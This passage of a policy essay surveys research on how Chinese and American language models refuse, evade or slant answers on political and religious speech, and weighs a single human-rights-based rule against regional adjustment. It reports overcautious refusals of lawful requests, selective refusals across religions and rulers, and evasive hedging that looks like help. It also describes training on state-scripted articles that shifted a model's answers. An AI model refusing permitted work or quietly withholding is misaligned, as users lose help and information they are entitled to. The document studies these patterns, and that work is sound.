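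Chinese and American models differ more clearly on plain factual questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

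Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the American range, so the refusals are much stronger evidence than the errors. Most of the models Pan and Xu tested date from 2023.

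DeepSeek refused a request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist from any country could get the same refusal, perhaps from a travel app built on DeepSeek whose maker never thought about Chinese politics.

The Oversight Board's tests add to the evidence that DeepSeek's refusals don't depend on its website's filters. The testers ran two DeepSeek models on Google's servers, and the models still refused far more criticism of restrictive governments. The models' yes-or-no opinions also favoured some countries' targets over others. All 60 that DeepSeek-V3 gave about Chinese targets were favourable, while only 2% of those DeepSeek-R1 gave about Turkish targets were.

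### Organising and criticising

In half of the requests by Liu and colleagues, the user wanted help organising people for a peaceful protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. In the other half, the user wanted to write an essay or opinion piece alone. Chinese models refused 59.7% of the organising requests and 32.6% of the writing requests, averaged over all the places.

The Chinese models often refused to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise in favour of a government policy, compared with 23.6% of requests to write in favour of it. Opposing a policy instead of supporting it raised the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, while organising instead of writing raised it by 27. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors left much harsh criticism alone but removed posts that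 could mobilise people.

Organising raised refusals by only about 8 points when the activity was non-political, such as a charity book drive, although the experiment had just 12 requests of this type. The average also combines very different results for the Chinese models. Doubao's refusals rose by 49 points when the user wanted to organise, while DeepSeek's fell by 2.

The models are less selective than the human censors in the earlier research. They refused 42% of requests to write criticism that involved no organising. To test whether the models could distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues gave them the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one. Three of the four Chinese models never refused, and they correctly labelled critical writing as not organising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify 61 of the 72 prompts about political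 organising in China.

The Chinese models refused many requests involving criticism, even though they could distinguish it from organising. One explanation is that a developer risks a penalty if its model helps with something forbidden, but loses little if the model refuses too much. A government can learn about corruption or failing policies by tolerating some criticism, but a developer doesn't get that benefit.

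Nearly all the American models' refusals, by contrast, concerned organising in China. Judging from the published averages, they refused a little under half of those requests but only about 1% of requests to write an opinion piece set in China. Writing an opinion piece can also get a user into trouble, but recruiting strikers in two Chinese cities is much riskier, so the difference looks like caution about the user's safety.

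The opinions the Oversight Board collected suggest the same thing. Models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. They mentioned risk when explaining 57% of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive jurisdictions. Most of the difference came from Llama and the two DeepSeek models.

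Whenever Llama gave a yes-or-no answer about supporting a target in a restrictive jurisdiction, the answer was no, usually because of human rights abuses. Yet it often answered that there were no good reasons to protest against the same governments, and it refused 30% of the requests for material criticising them. A model that had absorbed these governments' propaganda would probably have recommended supporting them at least sometimes.

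### The language of the question

The Board used only English, but the same request can get a different answer in another language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18, partly because the models evaded more often instead of refusing openly. They hedged heavily or sent the user to official channels in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

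If evasions count as refusals, the Chinese-language gap rises to 32 points, still about half the English gap. Counting only open refusals therefore misses much of what a model withholds in Chinese. Users may miss it too, because an evasive answer that directs them to a government petition office can look like help.

Language also affects American models through the text they learned from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence from Chinese newspapers to commercial chatbots. It searches CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that match about 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, had matches. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents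 that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share with matches reached almost 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from recognised government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer that excluded official Chinese newspapers would still collect most of this text.

Companies don't publish exactly what is in their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised the articles. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from them. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the Chinese web.

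To test whether state-scripted articles change a model's answers, researchers gave additional training to Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 of these articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. A version trained on general Chinese web text still answered that China was autocratic, so Chinese text alone does not produce the change.

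This is the best causal evidence in these studies, but it comes from a small, older model. The researchers also added the articles at the end of training, and they warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more. The effect could therefore be weaker in a commercial model, which learns from all its documents together.

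The commercial models' answers did differ with the language of the prompt, as expected. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer about half the time, as they would by guessing.

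Waight and colleagues then examined 37 countries, including Turkey, Thailand and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models were to its government in the local language compared with English. This finding is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and people writing in their languages may hold different views for reasons other than censorship. But the correlation and the Llama experiment together make state influence on the training text a plausible explanation.

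In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that the models' evaluations varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt.

With this kind of spillover, the model still answers the question. A Turkish emigrant in Berlin who asks about Turkish politics in Turkish gets an answer shaped partly by what newspapers in Turkey were free to print. The answer may be fluent and complete, and she has nothing to compare it with unless she asks again in another language. The effect is weaker for English speakers, although the extra training also shifted Llama's English answers somewhat.

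The pattern also appears in newer models. Messing, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, repeated the main tests on later models and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. A correlation of -1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. All the newer models favoured China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English, and they completed the state media phrases at much higher rates than the older models did. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both languages.

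### What causes the spillover

Deliberate restriction is the most natural explanation for Chinese models' refusals, because Chinese law requires developers to keep certain political content out of their answers. Pan and Xu tried to rule out other explanations. If the training text were the main cause, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply less capable, or built for customers with different tastes, they should also do badly on less sensitive political topics. On 30 such topics, the gap between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared.

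The second test does less than it seems to rule out the training text as the cause. Decades of censorship have removed the most sensitive events from the Chinese web, so a model trained on that text would also have the most trouble with those events. But missing knowledge should mostly produce wrong or vague answers, and the Chinese models mostly refused to answer. Deliberate restriction is therefore still more likely to be the main cause. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish a causal link with regulation.

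Deliberate restriction is less plausible for American models. Their developers probably train them to stay out of politics, which would explain why some rarely give opinions about any government, but not why they would treat some governments differently from others.

A second possibility is that the models enforce their developers' terms of use. The Oversight Board notes that all six companies in its study tell users not to break local laws. A model that had learned this rule too crudely might apply the law of the country the request is about instead of the law where the user lives. Gemini 3 Pro's references to lèse-majesté fit this explanation. But a company policy of obeying foreign insult laws should also have affected Gemini 3 Flash, which is presumably covered by the same terms and refused nothing, if the Board's main text is correct.

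Caution about users' safety explains more of the evidence. It fits the American models' refusals to help with organising in China, the higher refusal rate for flyers than for limericks, and the frequent mentions of risk. Such caution would also be defensible in some cases. A person in Bangkok who asks for a flyer against the king may not have considered the risk of prison, and a warning could help. A refusal is harder to defend, because the user may already know the danger or may live outside Thailand. But concern for safety doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, where protesting against the president is legal and fairly safe.

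The remaining possible explanation is training data, which could work in two opposite ways. State media may teach a model to approve of a government, as in the experiment with Llama 2. But news and human rights reports about arrests may teach it that criticising the government is dangerous, even though the writers wanted to expose the repression. The second explanation fits the Board's English-language results better, since Llama 4 Maverick disapproved of restrictive governments and still refused to criticise them. It could also explain the results for Taiwan, which often appears in texts about a possible war. No study has tested this explanation directly.

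The Oversight Board suspects that the weaker differences come from associations in the training data and the more consistent ones from post-training. Its study can't confirm this because it covered only the models' answers. It also can't separate the effect of a country's speech law from the effect of the danger of living there, because all five restrictive jurisdictions enforce such laws and have a "not free" rating from Freedom House. Including a freer country that still prosecutes insults to its head of state would have helped to separate the two effects.

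In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate safety refusals from political censorship. They extracted the topics from politically sensitive requests and asked models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal as censorship, because the new question contained nothing harmful. By this measure, most of the seven models censored something. But a cautious model might also decline a topic because a dangerous question might follow, so the method may count as censorship some of the overcaution it is meant to exclude.

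The evidence points to deliberate restriction in Chinese models and misdirected caution in American ones, with training data contributing to both. The conclusion about American models is less certain. Repeating the Board's requests with a sentence saying that both the user and the protest are in Brisbane would help test it. If the refusals disappeared, they were probably prompted by possible risk to the user. If they continued, the subject itself was the trigger.

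The newest models may also behave differently. In a September 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues included later American models than the Board did, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and still found more refusals about China. But they averaged these models' results with those of the much older GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much each model contributed.

Developers could answer many of these questions by comparing their models before and after post-training, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Developers have said little so far. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that the Associated Press (AP) asked several AI companies about the Board's study and received no immediate replies. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not respond to the AP's questions about the *Nature* paper.

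## The case for one rule everywhere

A model that will mock King Charles III but not the king of Thailand is applying two rules, and the simplest remedy is to apply one everywhere. The answer would then depend on what the user wants written, regardless of the user's location or the law of the country in question. But the developer still needs a source for the rule. National laws conflict, and a rule the company makes up has no authority outside the company, so supporters of a single rule usually turn to international human rights law.

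### The standard most states have accepted

The best-known version of the argument comes from David Kaye, who was the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018) is mainly about social networks, but its recommendations are addressed to technology companies in general. Kaye found the companies' speech rules vague and unpredictable, and argued that national laws don't suit a company whose users live in many countries. He wanted companies to recognise human rights law as "the authoritative global standard" and to hold their own rules to the three-part test that binds states under Article 19 of the ICCPR, which by his count 170 states had ratified.

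The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has far wider support than any other speech standard, but the number of countries that have joined overstates the agreement. China has signed the covenant without ratifying it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. Turkey has joined and still prosecutes people for insulting its president. Joining also doesn't commit a state to the Human Rights Committee's view that blasphemy laws violate the covenant. A developer that cites the covenant to justify letting its model mock prophets is therefore relying on the committee's expert interpretation, which many of the governments that joined reject.

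The covenant still gives a company a better argument against censorship than its own policies do. Kaye argues that a government can dismiss a company's house rules more easily than a treaty it has joined. Facebook used this argument in Thailand in 2020, according to *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (douek, 2021). The Thai government had ordered Facebook to block a million-member group that criticised the king. Facebook blocked the group, but invoked human rights law when it announced that it would challenge the order.

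Under Principle 23 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. If the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". According to the official commentary, companies have the same responsibility to respect human rights in every country. Where local conditions prevent them from meeting it fully, they should go as far as they can and be able to show that they tried.

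Principle 23 therefore supports a single default more than a rule without exceptions. A developer can't use it to justify ignoring a Turkish court, only to justify insisting on a written order, reading the order narrowly, challenging it and telling users about it, all of which Kaye recommends. The legal research institute BIICL lists further options, including delayed compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country.

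### Three requests

As an instruction to a model, the principle behind Resolution 16/18 could read:

*Help users criticise, contradict or mock any religion, its doctrines and its figures. Do not write anything that urges discrimination, hostility or violence against people because of their religion.*

The second sentence goes further than the resolution's call to criminalise incitement to imminent violence. A developer can justify a lower threshold because refusing to write a text doesn't send anyone to prison.

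If a user asks for an essay arguing that the Christian doctrine of the Trinity contradicts itself, the model should write it. Jews and Muslims have made this argument for centuries, and a ban on it would forbid ordinary theology. The model needs no information about the user to do this, though it could mention the legal risk if the user plans to publish in a country that punishes blasphemy.

A request for a leaflet urging readers to attack a congregation as it leaves a named temple is just as easy to decide. The model should refuse, whoever is asking. A historian or novelist may have a good reason to want such a leaflet, but the model can describe real examples or write the scene without producing a text somebody could print and hand out. Models already refuse most violent requests, as the Oversight Board's tests showed.

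The third user wants a poem mocking a prophet. Under the rule, the model should write it, because the poem ridicules a belief. But such satire easily turns into abuse of the prophet's followers. A poem might make fun of his claim to have met an angel and then call everyone who believes him vermin. The model has an advantage over a court because it writes the poem itself and can mock the claim without insulting the believers.

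Suppose the user adds that he will read the poem through a loudspeaker outside a mosque, in a town where a mob burned another mosque last week. The words are the same, but a court applying the Rabat factors could judge them differently.

A model can't do what that court does, because it has full information about only one of the six factors, the content and form of the text. It rarely has reliable information about the speaker, since a schoolchild and a preacher with a million followers can send identical requests. Its only evidence of intent is what the user chooses to reveal. It usually can't tell whether the text will reach nobody or half a country. A web search might turn up the local tensions, but only if the user names the town. The text's likely effect depends on all of these factors. Kaye complained that online speech lacks human context even on social networks, where a moderator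 can at least see who posted something and how people responded.

Developers should have the model assume it is talking to an ordinary user until the conversation suggests otherwise. The model would write a satirical poem about religion by default and stop once the user mentioned the loudspeaker. If it assumed the worst about the missing facts, it would refuse almost every such poem. Most people who ask for satire aren't planning to start a riot, and anyone who does use the poem that way must still answer to a court that can investigate those facts. An inciter who keeps his plans to himself will get his poem under this policy, though he could also have written it without help.

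### How companies measure up

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, use the covenant as a benchmark for AI companies. They consider the First Amendment the strongest protection for speech but reject it as a worldwide standard because it protects expression that would be illegal in many other democracies.

Researchers scored eight models and their developers on 27 questions about topics including speech policies, training and transparency, with a maximum score of 66 points. Up to 16 points came from a test in August and September 2025, in which each model received 64 lawful but controversial requests in English, on topics such as transgender athletes and Taiwan's sovereignty. Of these requests, 24 were for arguments supporting a position and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one. An answer that contradicted the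 request counted as a refusal.

| Model | Overall score | Arguments provided | Facebook posts written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 100% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 4 | 57.9% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.9% | 75% | 40% |

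The overall scores are a poor guide to what a model will write. Mistral's model did nearly everything the researchers asked but came sixth, because the company had made no public commitment to free speech and disclosed almost nothing about training. Grok leads in large part because it earned 11 of 16 points for terms and policies, where no other model earned more than 7. It probably scored well there because xAI had no policy on hate speech or disinformation for the researchers to criticise.

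It is odd to give credit for having no hate speech policy when the benchmark is the covenant, because Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit incitement. The researchers also left out all unlawful requests, so their test can't show whether a model would refuse the leaflet. The test covers only the half of the 16/18 rule on permitted speech, and none of the example topics they list is about religious doctrine.

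Their review of company policies is more useful. Google, Anthropic and Meta had publicly committed to international human rights law. Yet none of the seven companies with a hate speech policy explained which of the covenant's legitimate aims the policy served, and only Mistral defined precisely which groups its policy protected. A user who reads that a chatbot's policy forbids "hateful" content can't predict whether the chatbot will write the poem about the prophet.

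The same project, by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws and policies protect speech involving generative AI. The United States scored 93.8%, the European Union 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The US and EU scores are close even though the two treat hate speech differently. A single rule would probably cause far less conflict among democracies than between democracies and China.

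A written rule also needs testing for evasion. In a companion chapter to work by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University asked models to write social media posts on each side of opinion questions taken from news headlines. No model refused outright. But when they asked GPT and DeepSeek models for posts answering "no", 22% of the posts argued "yes".

### The treaty binds states, not companies

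No court can enforce the covenant against an AI developer, and Kaye acknowledges that the Guiding Principles aren't binding either. The usual reply is that companies now have enough power over speech to owe their users some of what states owe citizens. Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, writes that human rights law has become a relevant framework for businesses as well as states. A simpler reply is that a developer needs some rule about religious satire, and adopting a public one is better than inventing its own, even if no one forces it to.

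This answers the legal objection but not the practical one that a company can drop a voluntary standard whenever it becomes expensive. douek suspects that social networks embraced human rights law so quickly because it would hardly constrain them. She compares this to "bluewashing", in which companies use an association with the UN to improve their image without changing what they do. The vague hate speech policies of companies that had committed to human rights law fit her suspicion.

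Kaye proposes that companies publish a kind of case law, a collection of decisions showing how they apply their rules. This would work better for AI models than for social networks. A developer could publish a few hundred requests with the answers its rule calls for, and anyone could send the same requests from Istanbul, Bangkok and Chicago and compare the results.

### Whether the tests are too open to decide cases

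douek doubts that the covenant settles hard cases even for a company that takes it seriously. Its terms are broad, international and regional bodies interpret them differently, and weighing one right against another leaves the company plenty of room to do what it wanted anyway. On easy cases, she argues, the law adds little, since Facebook shouldn't need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong.

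One of her examples comes from Dvoskin (2019), in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*. The EU's highest court has allowed orders requiring a platform to filter out certain posts automatically, while the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty, forbids restraining speech before publication. Dvoskin concludes that Article 19 is compatible with both approaches. This matters for AI because a model refuses a request before the text exists. A law requiring models to refuse certain requests might therefore be allowed under EU law but violate the American Convention.

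douek proposes a good test, which is whether consulting human rights law would lead a company's lawyer to adopt a policy that the company would not otherwise have adopted. For many disputes on social networks the answer may well be no. For blasphemy and insults to rulers it is yes. A developer that followed the Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights here would have to fix a model that writes limericks about one king and refuses them about another. These are also subjects on which governments really do disagree, so they aren't easy cases in douek's sense.

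Douek's criticism is right about incitement, though. Under the covenant, offence to believers is a bad reason to refuse, but it is unclear exactly where hostility towards people begins, and how the covenant applies to Holocaust denial is also unsettled. Developers have to decide these questions themselves, and they should say so rather than claim that the treaty requires their answer. Douek accepts that human rights law may be the least bad option, because the alternatives are national laws and corporate discretion.

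### Refusing to write something does not silence the user

A model's refusal to write a poem is less serious than Turkey's prosecution of a man for a cartoon, which may send him to prison, because the model's users can still write the poem themselves or try another model. A company, like a human ghostwriter, also has its own interest in not writing things it finds distasteful.

This is a good objection for a single poem. In the 2025 assessment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 58% of the requested Facebook posts but supplied the arguments every time, so its users lost some help with drafting but no information. The loss is greater for people who write poorly in the language they need, or when every major model refuses the same request. It is greatest when a user wants facts, since Article 19 also covers seeking information.

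Selective refusal does a different kind of harm. A model that writes verse mocking one religion's prophet but refuses to do the same for another's treats users unequally, even if it silences nobody. A developer could avoid this by having its model decline all verse mocking religion. That would also be one rule everywhere, and the covenant doesn't oblige companies to produce satire. A developer can reasonably take from human rights law a duty to treat similar requests alike and to keep information available. Having the model write the poem goes beyond that duty, but it is a sensible choice for a product that offers to write almost anything else.

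Developers can change these refusals. The same think tank ran a smaller version of its test in February 2024, when Google's model accepted 46% of the requests and Anthropic's accepted 36%. In 2025 the companies' models accepted 91% and 73%, although the test included more requests.

### "Universal" may mean the developer's home culture

Most of the large Western developers are American, and a rule that permits mockery of prophets looks very American to people in Karachi. The OIC also described its rule against defaming religions as universal. The early social networks assumed that a single idea of free expression would suit every country, which douek considers one of their most naive assumptions. Kaye, who favours a global standard, warns that automated moderation based on the assumptions of a company's home country can discriminate against users elsewhere.

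Some Americans have the opposite complaint. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects that international law requires governments to ban a broad and ambiguous category of speech, a requirement that American courts and legislators don't recognise. This complaint would make no sense if the covenant simply restated American values. The 16/18 rule restricts hostility towards people more than the First Amendment does, but restricts insults to religion less than Pakistani law does.

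The more serious risk is that a model will apply the rule unevenly. A model trained mostly on English text may treat a joke about Jesus as satire and the same joke about Muhammad as hatred of Muslims, or may miss an insult that readers in Lahore would recognise. A developer can test for the first problem by requesting the same poem about several religions, in several languages, and comparing the refusals. Finding the second requires people who know the place, and Kaye recommends that companies employ such experts in every market where they operate. Neither measure requires a different rule for each country.

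### Governments that reject the rule may block the service

Pakistan banned YouTube for three years. According to Kaye, the ban forced Google to create a local version that was open to government demands to remove "offensive" content. Google held out for a long time but ended up with the kind of regional version that a single rule is supposed to avoid.

A developer can reply that everyone in the country can at least see a block and whose decision it was, whereas users may never notice when a model quietly evades a question. Governments also have something to lose when they block a tool that students and businesses use every day. And some threats have no effect, as has been the case so far with the order against Grok's whole account.

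But the visibility of a withdrawal doesn't help a pharmacist in Izmir who used the model to translate leaflets and never asked it for religious satire. She loses the model so that other people can use it for satire, most of which they could write themselves. The case for refusing to comply is much stronger when a government wants the model to deny a massacre than when it objects to a rude poem. A developer that values its rule should decide in advance which demands would make it leave a country, because it will probably give up more than it meant to if it decides under threat.

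### One rule is also one target

A single rule concentrates power over the model's speech, because anyone who changes it changes the answers in every country. Every government and pressure group therefore has a reason to try. Kaye describes how this happens on social networks. Platforms usually block a post only in the country whose law it breaks, but they usually remove a post everywhere if it breaks their own terms of service. Governments increasingly report posts under the terms of service, and so get them removed worldwide without going to court. A vague global ban on "hateful" output would let governments suppress an AI model's answers in the same way, which is another reason to write the rule precisely.

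The government of the developer's own country is best placed to pressure the company, since it can both regulate it and buy from it. That pressure can affect users abroad. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, required Chinese citizens to follow content rules that mirrored Chinese law or policy "anywhere in the world", Kaye reports. Chinese models with refusals trained into their weights go further, because they apply a Chinese rule to users of every nationality. Applying a rule everywhere is therefore not in itself a reason to trust it.

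The US government has mostly used its position as a customer to influence what AI models say. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the Ankara court's order against Grok, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. A company that loses a contract for breaking these conditions must also pay to shut the system down.

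The Office of Management and Budget followed with detailed instructions in December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under these, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. A published rule based on Resolution 16/18 would seem to qualify for that exception. But an official could call a ban on hostility towards a religious group ideological, since neither principle defines the word. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has said the order is mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion, so speech about religion is not its obvious target.

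The Office of Management and Budget also lets agencies ask whether a company has modified a model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Its instructions don't forbid such changes, but a developer that had trained its only model to follow a Turkish insult law might have to explain this to an American customer.

Neither document governs what developers offer the public. A single rule extends their effect to the public, because a company with one model for everybody may find it cheapest to meet the US government's requirements by retraining that model, which would also change it for users in Lagos and Jakarta. A separate government version would confine the change to government users.

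In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to warn more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could violate US consumer protection law. An American company therefore takes a risk if it resolves conflicts between national laws by applying the strictest one to everyone. A rule based on human rights law is safer because the company can say it chose the rule itself, without orders from a foreign government. Critics who see Article 20(2) as a foreign speech code may not accept this.

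A public standard from outside the company helps a developer resist its own government, just as it helps against foreign ones, because the developer can point to the text and outsiders can notice when its model departs from it. But home and foreign governments can apply different kinds of pressure. Turkey can fine an American developer or cut off its Turkish users, while the United States can change the law under which the whole company operates.

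## The case for adjusting by region

A developer that offers a model in Turkey is subject to Turkish law, even if its own published standard differs. This is the simplest reason to adjust a model by region. Countries also have some claim to set their own limits on speech, the same words are more dangerous in some places than in others, and a restricted model may serve people better than no model. These arguments justify different amounts of adjustment, so a developer can accept one and reject the rest.

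### Obeying the law

A company that does business in a country normally accepts its laws on tax, privacy and product safety, and it isn't obvious why speech should be different. If an American developer let its model write Holocaust denial for users in Germany because the First Amendment protects such speech, the developer would be applying American law in place of German law. A company that obeys only the laws it approves of is also exercising a power that no voters gave it.

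OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, requires models to work within "applicable legal constraints", which may depend on where the user and the deployer are.

But the legal argument doesn't justify restricting a student in Copenhagen or refusing a request that the law allows. A developer also has to check that a demand really is law, because a minister's phone call isn't, and the orders against Grok appear to rest on an article that Turkey's Constitutional Court had already found lacking in safeguards. Principle 23, under which companies should honour human rights as far as local law permits, also supports using the narrowest restriction that satisfies an order.

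### Whether a people may set its own limits

The legal argument explains why a company complies with a law but not why it should respect it, since a military government's decrees are law too. The argument from self-government is meant to supply that reason. Free speech competes with other things people value, and societies can reasonably balance them differently. Germany banned Holocaust denial because of its own history, and a company in San Francisco is badly placed to overrule that decision.

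Opinions about speech differ greatly between countries. For *The Boundaries of Free Speech and a Free Press* (2015), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people whether others should be able to make certain kinds of statement in public. The table shows the share who said yes for two of these, by country.

| Country | Criticise the government | Offend your religion or beliefs |
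| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 95% | 77% |
| Canada | 93% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 94% | 57% |
| Germany | 93% | 38% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 26% |
| Turkey | 52% | 24% |
| Japan | 67% | 24% |
| Pakistan | 54% | 20% |
| Jordan | 64% | 4% |
| Lebanon | 98% | 1% |

Almost nobody in Jordan or Lebanon wanted to allow speech that offended their own religion, yet nearly everyone in Lebanon wanted to allow criticism of the government. Even in Turkey, a narrow majority did. The figures therefore give some democratic support to restrictions on insulting religion and very little to restrictions that shield rulers. (Criticising a government is milder than insulting a president's mother, so some of these people may still support Article 299.)

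Another poll found public demand for blasphemy laws. Shortly before the General Assembly debated defamation of religions, WorldPublicOpinion.org asked whether governments should be able to fine or imprison people who publicly criticise a religion. Overall, 34% agreed, according to Christian Today's *Poll finds strong support for right to criticise religion*, but majorities wanted such criticism prohibited in Egypt (71%), Pakistan (62%) and Iraq (57%). So in those countries, at least, the demand from OIC governments had public support. Many people outside Muslim-majority countries also object to such speech. In Pew Research Center's 2015 figures, only 22% of Russians and 12% of Ukrainians would have allowed statements that offend their religion.

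But a government's restrictions are a poor guide to what its people want. Japan and Turkey had the same figure in the table, though the Oversight Board counted Turkey as restrictive and Japan as permissive. In 2021 The Future of Free Speech compared support for free speech in 33 countries with the freedom people had. The correlation was 0.55, so opinion accounts for only about 30% of the variation in freedom between countries. The organization's *Who Cares about Free Speech?* found that people in Turkey, Egypt and Russia, among others, had far less freedom than they wanted. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that in 31 of 35 countries, more people considered free speech very important than believed they fully had it.

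*Global Survey 2025* (The Future of Free Speech, 2025) reports an October 2024 repeat of the 33-country survey, with eight questions combined into an index of support for free speech. Venezuela scored 81.8 and Hungary 85.5, both above the United States at 80.7. In Venezuela, the most striking case, a developer that assumed the government's rules reflected the public's views would be badly wrong.

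Opinions also change. Between 2021 and 2024, people in Sweden, Poland, France, Japan and Israel became more willing to let the government prevent criticism of their religion. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, tolerance of statements that offend religious beliefs fell by 14 points, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*. Some people may also tolerate speech from others that they don't want AI to help produce. In the 2024 survey, The Future of Free Speech found strong support for letting governments and companies restrict generative AI, and less support for letting them restrict social media.

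Even an accurate poll can't settle what the 24% of Turks who would allow such speech may read in private. Self-government needs institutions that let a minority argue for changing the rule. A German can campaign openly to repeal the ban on Holocaust denial without denying the Holocaust. Denmark's parliament can reverse its law on holy books. But Thailand's law against insulting the king can deter people from arguing about his powers or the law itself. So the argument from self-government is fairly strong for Germany and weak for Thailand, however many Thais revere the monarchy.

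### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers have looked for ways to make models reflect more than one set of values, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many models lean towards the views of white, wealthy, liberal American men. If so, a developer that makes no regional adjustments is already spreading that group's outlook to other countries.

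Their paper defines three kinds of pluralism. Suppose a user asks whether people should be free to mock a prophet in public.

- *Overton pluralism.* The model gives every reasonable answer. Formally, its response to a question *x* is the set *W(x)* of all answers *y* for which the pair *(x, y)* belongs to *R*, the set of reasonable question-and-answer pairs. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. The user would read the case for allowing mockery and the case against.
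- *Steerable pluralism.* The model receives the question together with an attribute *a*, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a value, and its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. The user could ask for the view of a secular liberal or a conservative cleric.
- *Distributional pluralism.* The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population *G* would. With Pew's 2015 figures for Turkey, it would answer yes about 24% of the time. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but somebody who asks once gets a single answer, more or less at random.

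All three definitions require someone to choose a reference population first. If it is Americans, the view that people should be allowed to offend religion is obviously reasonable, because 77% hold it. If it is the Lebanese, that view probably falls outside the window of reasonable views, because only 1% hold it, and a model that followed the definition perfectly would leave it out. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, asking who the target population of a general model like ChatGPT should be and noting that somebody must decide which attributes a model may adopt.

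Steering a model raises the question of who chooses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both adapting a model to a culture and adapting it to an individual as steerable pluralism, but the two would produce opposite answers for an atheist in Karachi. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steering with "user sovereignty", which would let the atheist choose for herself. This is the more attractive option, but a government that wants its blasphemy law enforced won't accept a setting that any user can change, and steering works just as well when a ministry chooses for everyone.

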